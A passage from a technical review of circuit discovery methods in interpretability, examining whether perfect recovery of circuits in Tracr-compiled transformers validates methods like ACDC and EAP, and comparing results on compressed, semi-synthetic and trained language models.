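- `is_x` shared part of its space with the input dimension for "x", which carries nearly the same information.

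This is less of a challenge for circuit discovery than it sounds. The positions all come from the input, so overlap among them doesn't by itself connect previously unconnected components. Overlap between `is_x` and `frac_prevs` is what could give the MLP's useless edge to the output an effect, and the compression mostly avoided it.

Compression changed the variables in the sorting algorithm. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's (1 would mean they pointed the same way). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models store each token's target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed model seemed to use a number along a single dimension. They concede that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth. A reference circuit of heads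 and MLPs might still be correct, since the first MLP presumably still passes a target position to the second head, but a reference circuit of individual dimensions would not be.

There may also be a limit to how much superposition these programs can support. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed the reversal and sorting programs in a similar way, adding a ReLU after PᵀP so that small amounts of interference could cancel out. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and estimated the number of "effective features" from how evenly activation was spread across the learned features. For example, eight features count as eight if they are equally active, but as little more than one if one dominates and the other seven are faint.

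The reversal model began with 45 dimensions and about 0.3 effective features per dimension. Compression raised that ratio to about 1 but no higher. Further compression made the model lose features and eventually fail at the task. The sorting model showed the same pattern. The two tasks ended up with 12 and 10 effective features, both in compiled models and in transformers trained from scratch. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and suggest that superposition needs features that are usually inactive, whereas reversing or sorting a list uses most of them on every input. By the same measure, an early MLP in the small language model Pythia-70M has well over ten effective features per neuron.

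This is consistent with the overlapping positions in the proportion model. Lindner and colleagues looked at the angles between labelled dimensions, and several directions can overlap even when the effective number of features is no greater than the number of dimensions. But it suggests that compressing a small program can't reproduce the crowding in a language model.

### An off-circuit edge with an effect

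Write *p_i* for the direction that P assigns to variable *i* in the compressed stream. A component that reads variable *i* receives

```
(p_i · p_i) x_i  +  Σ (p_i · p_j) x_j      (sum over all j other than i)
```

The first term is the intended variable. The sum is interference, which vanishes when all the directions are orthogonal. If an experimenter ablates the edge that brings in *x_j* by replacing *x_j* with *x'_j*, the reading changes by (*p_i* · *p_j*)(*x'_j* − *x_j*). This change is non-zero whenever the two directions overlap and the two values differ.

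Suppose that compression leaves `is_x` and `frac_prevs` as unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, and that nothing else overlaps. The output layer now reads `frac_prevs` plus a tenth of `is_x`. The edge from the MLP to the output, which did nothing in the original model, begins to matter. With the clean input y, x, z, x, w and the corrupted input z, w, w, y, x, the summed squared errors are:

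| MLP-to-output edge | Output | Distance from the intact compressed model | Distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0, 0.6, 0.33, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Zero-ablated | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Resampled | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If ACDC is scored on matching the intact model, it now keeps this edge under zero ablation at any threshold up to 0.02. A threshold of 0.001, which gave perfect recovery before compression, therefore returns one edge too many. If ACDC is instead scored on matching the correct answer, as Conmy and colleagues did for compiled programs, removing the edge *reduces* the error, so ACDC discards it at every positive threshold. Whether ACDC makes a mistake now depends on the metric, which made no difference to this edge when its effect was exactly zero.

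Keeping the edge isn't obviously a mistake, because the edge affects what the compressed model does, and a faithful account of the model's errors would have to include it. But it plays no part in the program, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model computes proportions.

As the overlap grows, the effect of zero-ablating the edge grows with its square. At a dot product of about 0.29, it reaches 0.17, the effect of the positional edge, which is the weakest true edge in the circuit. Beyond that point, a method that scores each edge by ablating it alone ranks a false edge above a true one, and no threshold gives perfect recovery. (ACDC's limit is different because it decides about the MLP's edge before it tests the positional one.)

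Nonlinear components can remove interference or make it much worse. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* describes interference as the drawback of representing more features than there are dimensions, and says a network needs nonlinear filtering to deal with it. For example, if a ReLU neuron switches on only when its input exceeds 0.5, a leak of 0.1 doesn't change its output when the variable it reads is 0. At such inputs, the off-circuit edge again has exactly zero effect.

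Compiled attention heads amplify small overlaps between variables' directions, because Tracr multiplies their scores by 100. Suppose that `is_x` leaks into the position information the proportion model's head uses as its keys, adding 0.01 to the match for every "x" token. That adds 1 to the token's score, which multiplies its attention weight by about 2.7 relative to the other selected tokens. After y, x, the head would output 0.73 instead of 0.5. In a graph that separates a head's query, key and value inputs, the edge from the MLP to the key is not part of the circuit, but a 1% overlap would give it a large effect.

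Interference of this kind also occurs in language models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls it a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a trained transformer with an effective connection from the token "IN" to a token that never follows it in the training data, so whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the model's predictions worse. A discovery method run on such a model has to deal with edges that measurably affect the output but serve no function.

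### Idle components stay idle

Compression leaves a large part of the graph unchanged, including the all-zero components, as Gupta and colleagues point out. A component that writes nothing still writes nothing after multiplication by P, and interference in the input has no effect on a component whose weights are all zero.

The proportion model's graph has 15 edges, counting its two idle layers and one edge for each pair of components. Four are in the reference circuit for zero ablation. Of the other 11, nine begin or end at an idle component, so their effects stay at exactly zero however much the stream is compressed. Only two, from the MLP to the output and from the input to the output, have zero effect because each variable has its own directions. Even if compression gave both of them larger effects than all four circuit edges, a method that ranked edges by effect would correctly order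 36 of the 44 pairs of one circuit edge and one off-circuit edge, for an AUC of 0.82. A high score on a compressed model could therefore come mainly from idle components, so it would be better to report the two groups of off-circuit edges separately.

No one seems to have published circuit discovery results on a compressed compiled model. Lindner and colleagues compared layer outputs, and Bereska and colleagues counted features, but neither group searched for the circuit. Miller and colleagues, and O'Neill and Bui, got their perfect scores on models with Tracr's ordinary layout, so for now any estimate of how much these methods depend on separate directions has to come from calculation.

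The experiment would take little compute. Someone could compress the proportion model to each size from 14 dimensions down to four, ablate every edge, and note the size at which each method first makes an error. Because P is known, the experimenter could also calculate how much each pair of variables overlaps and check whether the false edges are the ones the overlap predicts. A rotated but uncompressed model would be a good control, since any method that failed on it would be relying on the axes or affected by rounding errors.

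### Several known circuits in one model

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition, where a model stores features in fewer dimensions and recovers them later, from computational superposition, where it computes with more features than it has neurons. Tracr's compression can produce only the first kind, because it compresses the residual stream but keeps the weights inside each head and MLP frozen. Gupta and colleagues' semi-synthetic models don't provide the second kind either, since each performs a single task and, as they acknowledge, has too few features to show superposition. They suggest training models that implement many circuits.

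*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) made a start on this. Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether there are more left parentheses than right ones, removing repeated neighbours from a string, and removing every token that has appeared before. They then trained several of these circuits into one transformer so that the circuits shared MLPs. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and they assigned an otherwise unused attention head to read it.

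Like Gupta and colleagues, Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained the model to respond to swapped activations as the chosen circuit would, but they changed the penalty on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues had swapped the activations of one such component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that two heads outside the circuit could then both perform the same computation that the penalty was meant to prevent, so that swapping either one alone made no difference. They therefore swapped a random half of the components outside the circuit, on average, at each step.

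Combining tasks caused problems that single-task models don't have. Swapping activations between inputs from different tasks could pair a task's identifier with tokens outside that task's vocabulary, such as the letter "c" in a parenthesis problem. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary, and describe their whole procedure as messy.

In such a model, the interesting edges for circuit discovery lead from one task's attention heads into an MLP that another task also uses. When the model is checking parentheses, a head that looks for repeated letters is off-circuit but still active, and the MLP may need its output on other inputs. Training should make the head's effect on the MLP small during parenthesis problems, but it can't guarantee that the effect is exactly zero. A method would have to distinguish connections that matter to this task from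 those that matter only to another, as it must in a language model but not in an ordinary compiled program.

It is not known whether the circuits overlap inside the MLPs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped the MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs, but ran out of time to check. An MLP with enough neurons could use separate ones for each task. They also kept the tasks in separate attention heads, and they do not report running ACDC or any other discovery method. They planned to test sparse autoencoders on the models, and foresaw that if a method failed to find the expected structure, it would be unclear whether the method was at fault or training had not produced that structure. Circuit discovery would face the same problem.

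## Whether small graphs without duplicate mechanisms make recovery easy

The proportion program runs on one MLP and one attention head, while GPT-2 small has 12 MLPs and 144 heads. Compiled models could be easy to search just because they are small. They also compute each variable in only one place, whereas a trained model may have several components that can do the same job. The lack of duplicates probably explains more of the perfect scores than the graph's small size does, because ACDC fails on an even smaller model in which either of two heads can do the task alone.

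### Small graphs and sparse weights

A small graph has few components and therefore few possible edges. A model has sparse weights if most of the weights inside its components are zero. A model can have either property without the other. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse language models have huge graphs because every neuron and channel is a node. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a trained model that continues repeated sequences and has two layers of eight heads. Its graph has only 305 edges, but its weights aren't sparse.

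Even a large graph is easy to search if enough of its edges have zero effect. For example, adding 2,000 idle heads to the second attention layer of the proportion model would give it about 34,000 edges, more than GPT-2 small has. Every new edge would have exactly zero effect, so ACDC would find the same circuit at the same thresholds, only more slowly.

### The odds of perfect recovery by luck

Suppose a method ranks the edges at random. If the graph has *N* edges and the reference circuit has *k*, perfect recovery requires those *k* edges to take the top *k* places, in any order. The probability is

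```
1 / C(N, k),   where C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)
```

On the simplified six-edge proportion graph, a random ranking of the edges is perfect 1 time in 20 for the three-edge reference circuit and 1 time in 15 for the four-edge one. A developer who tried ten random rankings against the three-edge circuit and published the best would have a 40% chance of reporting an AUC of 1.0.

Conmy and colleagues used a finer graph. They give no edge total for the compiled models, but their totals for trained models (305, 1,377 and 32,923) exactly fit one rule. The input and every component have an edge to the query, key and value of each later head, to each later MLP, and to the output. Each head also has three internal edges, one from each of its query, key and value. For the two-layer proportion model, this rule gives 29 edges if tokens and positions enter as one input, or 38 if they enter separately.

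The published AUCs suggest that the graph has 38 edges. An AUC is the fraction of pairs of one reference edge and one off-circuit edge in which the reference edge ranks higher. With ten reference edges out of 38, there are 10 × 28 = 280 pairs, and the published scores of 0.525, 0.679 and 0.829 correspond to 147, 190 and 232 pairs. With 29 edges there would be 190 pairs, and no whole number of pairs would give 0.525 or 0.829.

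If the counting rule is right, the same check indicates that the reversal model has four layers rather than three. Three layers would give 55 or 68 edges, and each total makes one of the published scores impossible. Four layers would give 89 or 106 edges, and both totals fit the published scores.

| Graph | Edges | Reference edges | Chance that a random ranking is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion, simplified, resample ablation | 6 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
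| Proportion, simplified, zero ablation | 6 | 4 | 1 in 15 |
| Proportion, as scored for ACDC | 38 | 10 | 1 in 473 million |
| Reversal, as scored for ACDC | 89 or 106 | 15 | below 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Luck therefore can't explain ACDC's perfect scores. But even a method with only crude information can do far better than chance. In the 38-edge graph, 20 of the 28 off-circuit edges begin or end at an idle component. A method that identified only the idle components and ranked the other 18 edges at random would score perfectly about 1 time in 44,000.

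The odds of recovering the circuit by chance also depend on the reference circuit. The four-layer reversal graph has 77 edges, excluding the heads' internal edges, which AutoCircuit doesn't list. A random ranking would find the ten-edge circuit for zero ablation about once in a trillion attempts, but the two-edge circuit for resample ablation once in 2,926.

### Circuits in trained models have more competitors

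The trained-model circuits that Conmy and colleagues used are larger than the compiled ones, but they take up a much smaller share of their graphs:

| Task | Edges in the graph | Reference edges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (compiled) | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Reversal (compiled) | 89 or 106 | 15 | 17% or 14% |
| Completing Python docstrings | 1,377 | 37 | 2.7% |
| Picking a later year (Greater-Than) | 32,923 | 262 | 0.8% |
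| Completing a sentence with a name | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% |

The size of a trained model's reference circuit depends partly on researchers' choices. The published Greater-Than circuit connects all earlier layers to the queries of certain heads in the middle of the model. Those edges would have made up more than half of the reference circuit, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by connecting only the early MLPs to those queries.

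A method has many more chances to make a mistake on a large graph. Suppose, for illustration, that each off-circuit edge independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than the weakest edge of the circuit. The proportion graph has 28 off-circuit edges, so the method would recover the circuit perfectly 97% of the time. On the docstring graph, which has 1,340 off-circuit edges, it would succeed 26% of the time. On the name-completion graph it would almost never succeed, because about 32 of the 31,882 off-circuit edges would outrank the weakest circuit edge.

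So a small graph makes perfect recovery easier for a method that makes occasional mistakes. In compiled models, exact zeros also remove the 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake on most off-circuit edges.

### What an AUC can resolve

On a small graph, AUC changes in large steps. The six-edge graph with three reference edges has nine pairs of one circuit edge and one off-circuit edge, so a ranking without ties can have only ten different scores, and the best imperfect one is 0.89. On the 38-edge graph, moving one off-circuit edge from the bottom of a perfect ranking to the top lowers the AUC by 0.036, and moving one circuit edge from the top to the bottom lowers it by 0.1. Two methods whose AUCs differ by a few hundredths may therefore rank only one edge differently.

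Larger gaps in AUC are more informative. Under zero ablation, ACDC ranks all 280 pairs of the proportion model correctly and HISP gets 90 wrong, too many for one misplaced edge to explain. But a single cause, such as a bad gradient at one head, can produce several errors, so the 90 errors aren't independent evidence. AUC also can't distinguish between methods that both score 1.0, even if one barely separates the weakest true edge from the false edges and the other does so by a wide margin.

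On a large graph, the AUC can take many values, but it can be high despite many errors. Greater-Than has 32,661 off-circuit edges. A method could rank 327 of them above all 262 circuit edges and still have an AUC of 0.99, even though none of its top 262 edges would be in the reference circuit. For trained models, it would help to report the share of kept edges that are correct alongside the AUC.

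### When either of two components is enough

In the proportion model, only one MLP computes `is_x`, and only one edge carries it to the head. Cutting that edge removes the head's only source of `is_x`, so the damage shows how much the model relies on the edge. Testing edges one at a time therefore works well here.

It can fail completely when two components provide the same information. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy transformer with one layer, two heads and an MLP that computes

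```
1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
```

where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the two heads. The result is 0 if both are 0, and 1 if either or both are 1, so the MLP acts as an OR gate. On the single test input, both heads output 1. The reference circuit includes the edges from both heads to the MLP.

ACDC with zero ablation finds only one of the two heads. When it removes the first head's edge, the other head keeps the output at 1, so the error doesn't rise and ACDC discards the edge. Removing the second head's edge then changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Which head ends up in the circuit depends only on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

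HISP found neither head. When both heads output 1, the ReLU receives −1, where its slope is zero, so the gradient is zero and both heads score zero. Subnetwork probing found one head and several unnecessary nodes, and Conmy and colleagues weren't sure why it included some of them.

By the counting rule above, this toy model has 19 or 27 edges, fewer than the proportion model's 38. With the same type of ablation, ACDC recovers the larger graph perfectly but misses half of the gate's inputs in the smaller one, so a small graph is not enough to make recovery easy.

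ACDC's answer is defensible, since one head is enough to produce the output and a circuit should contain nothing superfluous. But someone who read the circuit as a description of the model would wrongly expect the model to fail without that head. Kevin Wang's team, which traced GPT-2's name-completion circuit, therefore also asked whether a circuit is complete, meaning that removing components affects it in the same way as it affects the full model.

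An experimenter can detect an OR gate by working in the other direction, ablating both inputs and then restoring them one at a time. This has the opposite weakness, because it misses components that work only together:

| | Remove one input | Remove both, then restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough (OR) | output unchanged | output restored |
| Both inputs are needed (AND) | output lost | output still missing |

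Conmy and colleagues say that the toy model has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which would help most with real language models. Duplicates can arise even in a small trained model. Their model for continuing repeated sequences has a graph of only 305 edges, yet in one run ACDC found two second-layer heads that both perform the final lookup. This was also the model on which the order of testing changed the results, possibly because ACDC can discard one of two such heads and keep the other.

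### Backup heads in GPT-2

In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When an experimenter removes them, other heads that previously did little make up for much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes both groups look unimportant when tested separately.

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one. Removing the main name movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, to keep the backups from compensating, the margin fell by another 0.57.

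To find such backups, their method starts from a set S of main heads that the user already knows. It measures how strongly ablating each remaining head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with S removed:

```
score of a head = effect with S removed − effect in the intact model
```

A backup head scores highly because its effect grows once the main heads are removed, whereas a head that never does anything has no effect before or after their removal. A score that relies only on a head's activation or ablation effect in the intact model could not distinguish this inactive head from a completely dormant backup, since both quantities are zero for both heads.

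GPT-2 small has eight documented backup heads for this task, among 141 candidates. In the first version of the paper, ablating heads one at a time ranked the backups with an AUC of 0.33, worse than chance, and the new method raised this to 0.91. In a revised version, the AUCs are 0.603 and 0.941. The revision nearly halves the improvement, mostly because the baseline score is higher, but ablating heads one at a time works poorly in both versions.

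In the first version, the method reached an AUC of only 0.60 when it had to identify the main heads too, so these numbers don't mean that it can find a whole circuit by itself. A much simpler score, based on which heads are active together with the main heads, did nearly as well at finding the backups, with 0.93 in the revised version. But when Gong and colleagues removed the heads each method selected, removing the simpler method's heads came less close to the effect of removing the documented backups.

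Small differences in AUC are also hard to interpret with only eight backups, as they are on the compiled programs. In the first version, Gong and colleagues therefore built a synthetic benchmark with 100 planted backups. Their method scored 0.90 on it, while testing units one at a time scored 0.42.

Tracr could probably provide a similar test inside a transformer. A programmer could write a RASP program that computes `is_x` twice and passes on the larger of the two values. If the compiler kept the copies separate, the reference circuit would include both, but removing just one with zero ablation would leave the answer unchanged. A method's perfect score on the ordinary proportion program wouldn't predict whether it could find both copies.

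### Helpers outside the textbook circuit

Components can also be missing from a circuit because they assist the main mechanism without duplicating it. The best-known simple circuit in a trained transformer is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reaches "Durs", the circuit predicts "ley". In the textbook version described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a head in an earlier layer records the previous token at each position, and a later induction head uses this record to find the token that followed "Durs" last time. According to the survey, the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

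*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an idea of how much the textbook induction heads leave out. The study grouped heads using only the model's weights, and freezing the heads in one group at their average outputs removed nearly all of the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. The five heads that researchers would identify as induction heads from their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of that ability, and the others in the group had almost no effect individually. The group's effect held in six models, but in the larger ones the group could include more than half of a layer's heads, so it is far from a minimal circuit.

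Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied models closer in size to Tracr's. They trained transformers with one attention head per layer and no MLPs on two-step lookups. For example, if the text contains the pairs "a b" and "b c", the model has to answer "a" with "c". They broke down each head's weights into elementary actions, such as attending to the previous position, and removed the actions that did not affect performance.

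In a five-layer model, seven of these units remained. Four were essential to the lookup, and three were helpers that reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. The model was right 92.2% of the time with all seven, but only 59.4% of the time without the helpers. The paper's main text says that such helpers improve accuracy only marginally, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of almost 33 percentage points. The figures come from one small model, so they don't show how common strong helpers are.

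In the trained model, some attention goes to the wrong tokens, and other parts of the weights reduce the resulting error. A compiled model doesn't need this correction because its heads already give almost no attention to irrelevant tokens.

The helpers are also too fine-grained to appear in the graphs on which ACDC and the other methods got perfect scores. Musat and colleagues point out that a search over whole heads can't detect them, because they are directions within a head's weights. If a helper shares a head with an essential unit, a method that correctly keeps the head gets full credit on an edge-level test, even if nobody notices that the head does two things.

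## Whether results on compiled models carry over to trained models

Developers test methods on compiled models because they want to use them on trained ones, so the disagreement about perfect recovery is partly about how well the methods will work on trained models. If perfect recovery validates a method, the methods that recovered compiled circuits should also do well on more realistic models. Methods that tied on compiled models should get different results on realistic ones if the compiled models were too easy. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinarily trained model, so researchers test methods on small models trained to contain a known circuit, or on language models where they can measure only faithfulness.

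### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues build a semi-synthetic model by starting with a compiled model and a new transformer, which usually has more attention heads. They match each component of the compiled circuit to a component of the new model, then train the new model with three penalties. The first applies when they overwrite matching components in both models with activations from another input and the outputs differ. The second applies when they overwrite a component outside the circuit and the new model's answer is no longer correct. The third applies when the new model gives a wrong answer with nothing overwritten. Training continues until the model passes both overwriting tests on all the validation data, which usually takes one to eight hours on one GPU.

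The penalty on components outside the circuit is the new part of the method. When Gupta and colleagues left it out, the models still gave the right answers, but some of the computation moved into those components.

### The ranking on 16 semi-synthetic models

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of these models and compared their edge AUCs. The methods were ACDC, subnetwork probing (SP) with a mask on either nodes or edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen score of the first method beats a randomly chosen score of the second, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference:

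| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| ACDC and node SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| ACDC and edge SP | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG and edge SP | 0.51 | 0.31 |

ACDC clearly beat node SP and plain EAP, and it was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is substantially better than edge SP, but the effect size is 0.54, and on the scale they use even a small effect starts at 0.56. The difference also isn't significant after a standard correction for their ten pairwise comparisons, which lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005. It is safer to rank ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP together at the top.

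The p-value of 0.03 probably comes from a signed-rank test, which compares the methods model by model. Gupta and colleagues name a test for two unrelated groups, but with an effect this tiny, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The smallest p-values they report are also exactly those that a signed-rank test on 16 pairs can produce. Comparing model by model is better because every method ran on the same models. The result suggests that ACDC beat edge SP fairly consistently, but by very little.

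Part of this ranking matches the one on compiled programs. With zero ablation, ACDC also came first on those programs, and HISP, which is nearly the same calculation as attribution patching, came last. Node SP is at the same disadvantage in both comparisons, since Gupta and colleagues also count every edge between two nodes it keeps. Masking edges instead of nodes helped on the semi-synthetic models too.

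When Miller and colleagues gave all three methods suitable reference circuits, ACDC, edge-level SP and edge-level HISP all scored 1.0 on both compiled programs. On the semi-synthetic models, however, plain EAP falls far behind. A gradient method can therefore recover two compiled circuits perfectly and still do badly on slightly more realistic models, as one would expect if the compiled test is too easy. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differ, but the gap is large.

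The semi-synthetic test may also be easy, because half of its circuits probably contain only one component. In eight of the 16 models, all the circuit's components have the same effect under each of three types of ablation, which is what a single-component circuit would show. The tasks also suggest this, since they include checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters and classifying each token by its emoji, which a single MLP can do. Such a circuit tests whether a method can find one component among several unused ones, but hardly tests whether it can trace a computation from one component to the next. Even so, on the odd-or-even task every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

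### How closely the semi-synthetic models resemble trained ones

To check how realistic their models were, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on three versions of the same tasks: compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinarily trained. At a range of thresholds, they set the components ACDC had rejected to their average activations and measured the remaining accuracy. They then compared how accuracy changed with the threshold in each version. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinarily trained models was 0.80 for the semi-synthetic models and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

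This shows that semi-synthetic models respond more like trained models when pruned with ACDC. It can't show that ACDC finds the right circuit in the trained models, since their circuits are unknown. Models trained without the penalty on components outside the circuit had an even higher correlation, 0.86, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. If the difference is real, the penalty that makes the circuit certain also makes the models somewhat less realistic.

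Gupta and colleagues also compared ACDC's scores on the compiled and semi-synthetic versions of each task. ACDC found the right nodes at least as well in the compiled version for almost every task, and the right edges at least as well for all but five. This mostly supports the view that compiled models are easier. In those five tasks, though, ACDC found edges better in the semi-synthetic version, so its edge score on the compiled version must have been below 1.0. The cause could be a reference circuit that doesn't suit the ablation, which might also explain Conmy and colleagues' low scores, but Gupta and colleagues don't investigate this.

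The choice of ablation also matters for semi-synthetic models, because their training allows components outside the circuit to add constants, which zero ablation removes. In eight of the 16 models, zero-ablating some component outside the circuit changed at least 1% of outputs. In the most extreme case, a model that subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones, zero-ablating one outside component changed every output, although resampling any of them changed almost none. In a model that detects spam, zero ablation gave the opposite of the expected result, changing no outputs when applied to the circuit's own component but 10% when applied to one outside it.

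Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Both could be right. Either way, a developer who ran a method on the spam model with zero ablation would probably get a low score for reasons that have little to do with the method.

Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is more disruptive than ablating one component. In the semi-synthetic proportion model, mean-ablating one outside component changed at most 9% of outputs by 0.05 or more. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all of them together, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct answer. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised accuracy to 84%, but 0.25 is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary faithfulness test would therefore reject the circuit the model was trained to have. The 14 classification models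 did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. Gupta and colleagues have since added 69 models, for which they adopted Anders and Garriga-Alonso's practice of overwriting many outside components at once during training.

### Built-in and discovered circuits under the same tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, approached the question from the other side. They tested circuits instead of discovery methods, to find out whether the published circuits of trained models have the properties that people expect of a circuit. They wrote three strict tests:

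- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

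They applied these tests to the two compiled programs and to four circuits from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python docstrings | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing a sentence with a name | fail | fail | fail |
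| Picking a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits were almost guaranteed to pass the tests. Shi and colleagues say in an appendix that they couldn't apply the equivalence test to them, because the circuit never does better or worse than the model. The minimality test is also easy to pass when irrelevant edges have no effect. These results confirm that the tests behave sensibly on a perfect circuit, as Shi and colleagues intended, but they add little evidence about compiled models.

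The failures are more informative. The year circuit did better than the full model on only 7% of inputs, and the name-completion circuit on 24%, so both lack something that the full model uses. They also contain edges they don't need, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year circuit and about 20% from the name-completion circuit with little effect on faithfulness. However, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model.

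Some of the passes are doubtful too. The docstring circuit passes minimality in the main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from irrelevant ones. The circuit for repeated sequences passes independence because the test found no relation between the two performances, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test misses a relation that exists. That circuit also came from ACDC with zero ablation, so the result is encouraging for ACDC on a small trained model, but the circuit isn't an independent reference for testing the method.

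Circuits from trained models may do worse because researchers traced them imperfectly, in which case better methods would find cleaner circuits. Or the models may not contain clean circuits for these tasks, because many components each contribute a little. If so, a method's ability to recover compiled circuits would be less useful than it seems, since the trained models would have no clean circuits to recover. Shi and colleagues' tests can't distinguish these explanations, because the published circuits would fail in either case.

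### Scoring methods on language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared discovery methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It scores each circuit's faithfulness as

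```
f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))
```

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the corrupted input. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. It can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the GPT-2 heads that make the correct name less likely.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under *f* as the circuit grows, so circuits score higher for outperforming the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between *f* and 1. Its best possible value is 0, and outperforming the model makes it worse. CMD is the better score for studying everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly.

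They also trained one semi-synthetic model with a known circuit for name completion, which makes it possible to compare correctness on that model with faithfulness on GPT-2:

| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CPR, GPT-2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
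| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| EAP with resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |

Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods on both models, and the rank correlation between AUC on the known circuit and CMD on GPT-2 is about −0.03, so the two scores hardly agree. Exact patching, which ablates each edge instead of estimating the effect, accounts for much of the disagreement because it did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit but best on GPT-2. Excluding exact patching raises the correlation to only about 0.35.

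Exact patching may have done worse because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time. It also tests every edge separately, so it can miss redundant components. Neither explanation accounts for its success on GPT-2, where the same limits applied. The comparison included only one model with a known circuit, so the disagreement could also come from a peculiarity of that model.

EAP with mean ablation also ranks differently on compiled and trained models, and here the reason is clearer. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with resample ablation, which put circuits found with mean ablation at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues' point about matching the ablation to the reference circuit therefore applies to trained models too, even though the benchmark has no reference circuits for them and scores faithfulness instead. *CircuitKIT* likewise warns that the ablation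 used in a faithfulness test can reverse the ranking of methods.

Integrated gradients' improvement on EAP is one result that holds up across the different tests. It appeared on the 16 semi-synthetic models, for which Gupta and colleagues cite the version that interpolates activations. That version also beat plain EAP on the known name-completion circuit, by 0.81 to 0.73, and had higher CPR in seven of 11 comparisons on language models. The version that interpolates inputs had higher CPR than plain EAP in all 11, but did slightly worse on the known circuit. Both versions beat plain EAP less consistently on CMD.

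### Whether failure on small models predicts failure on large ones

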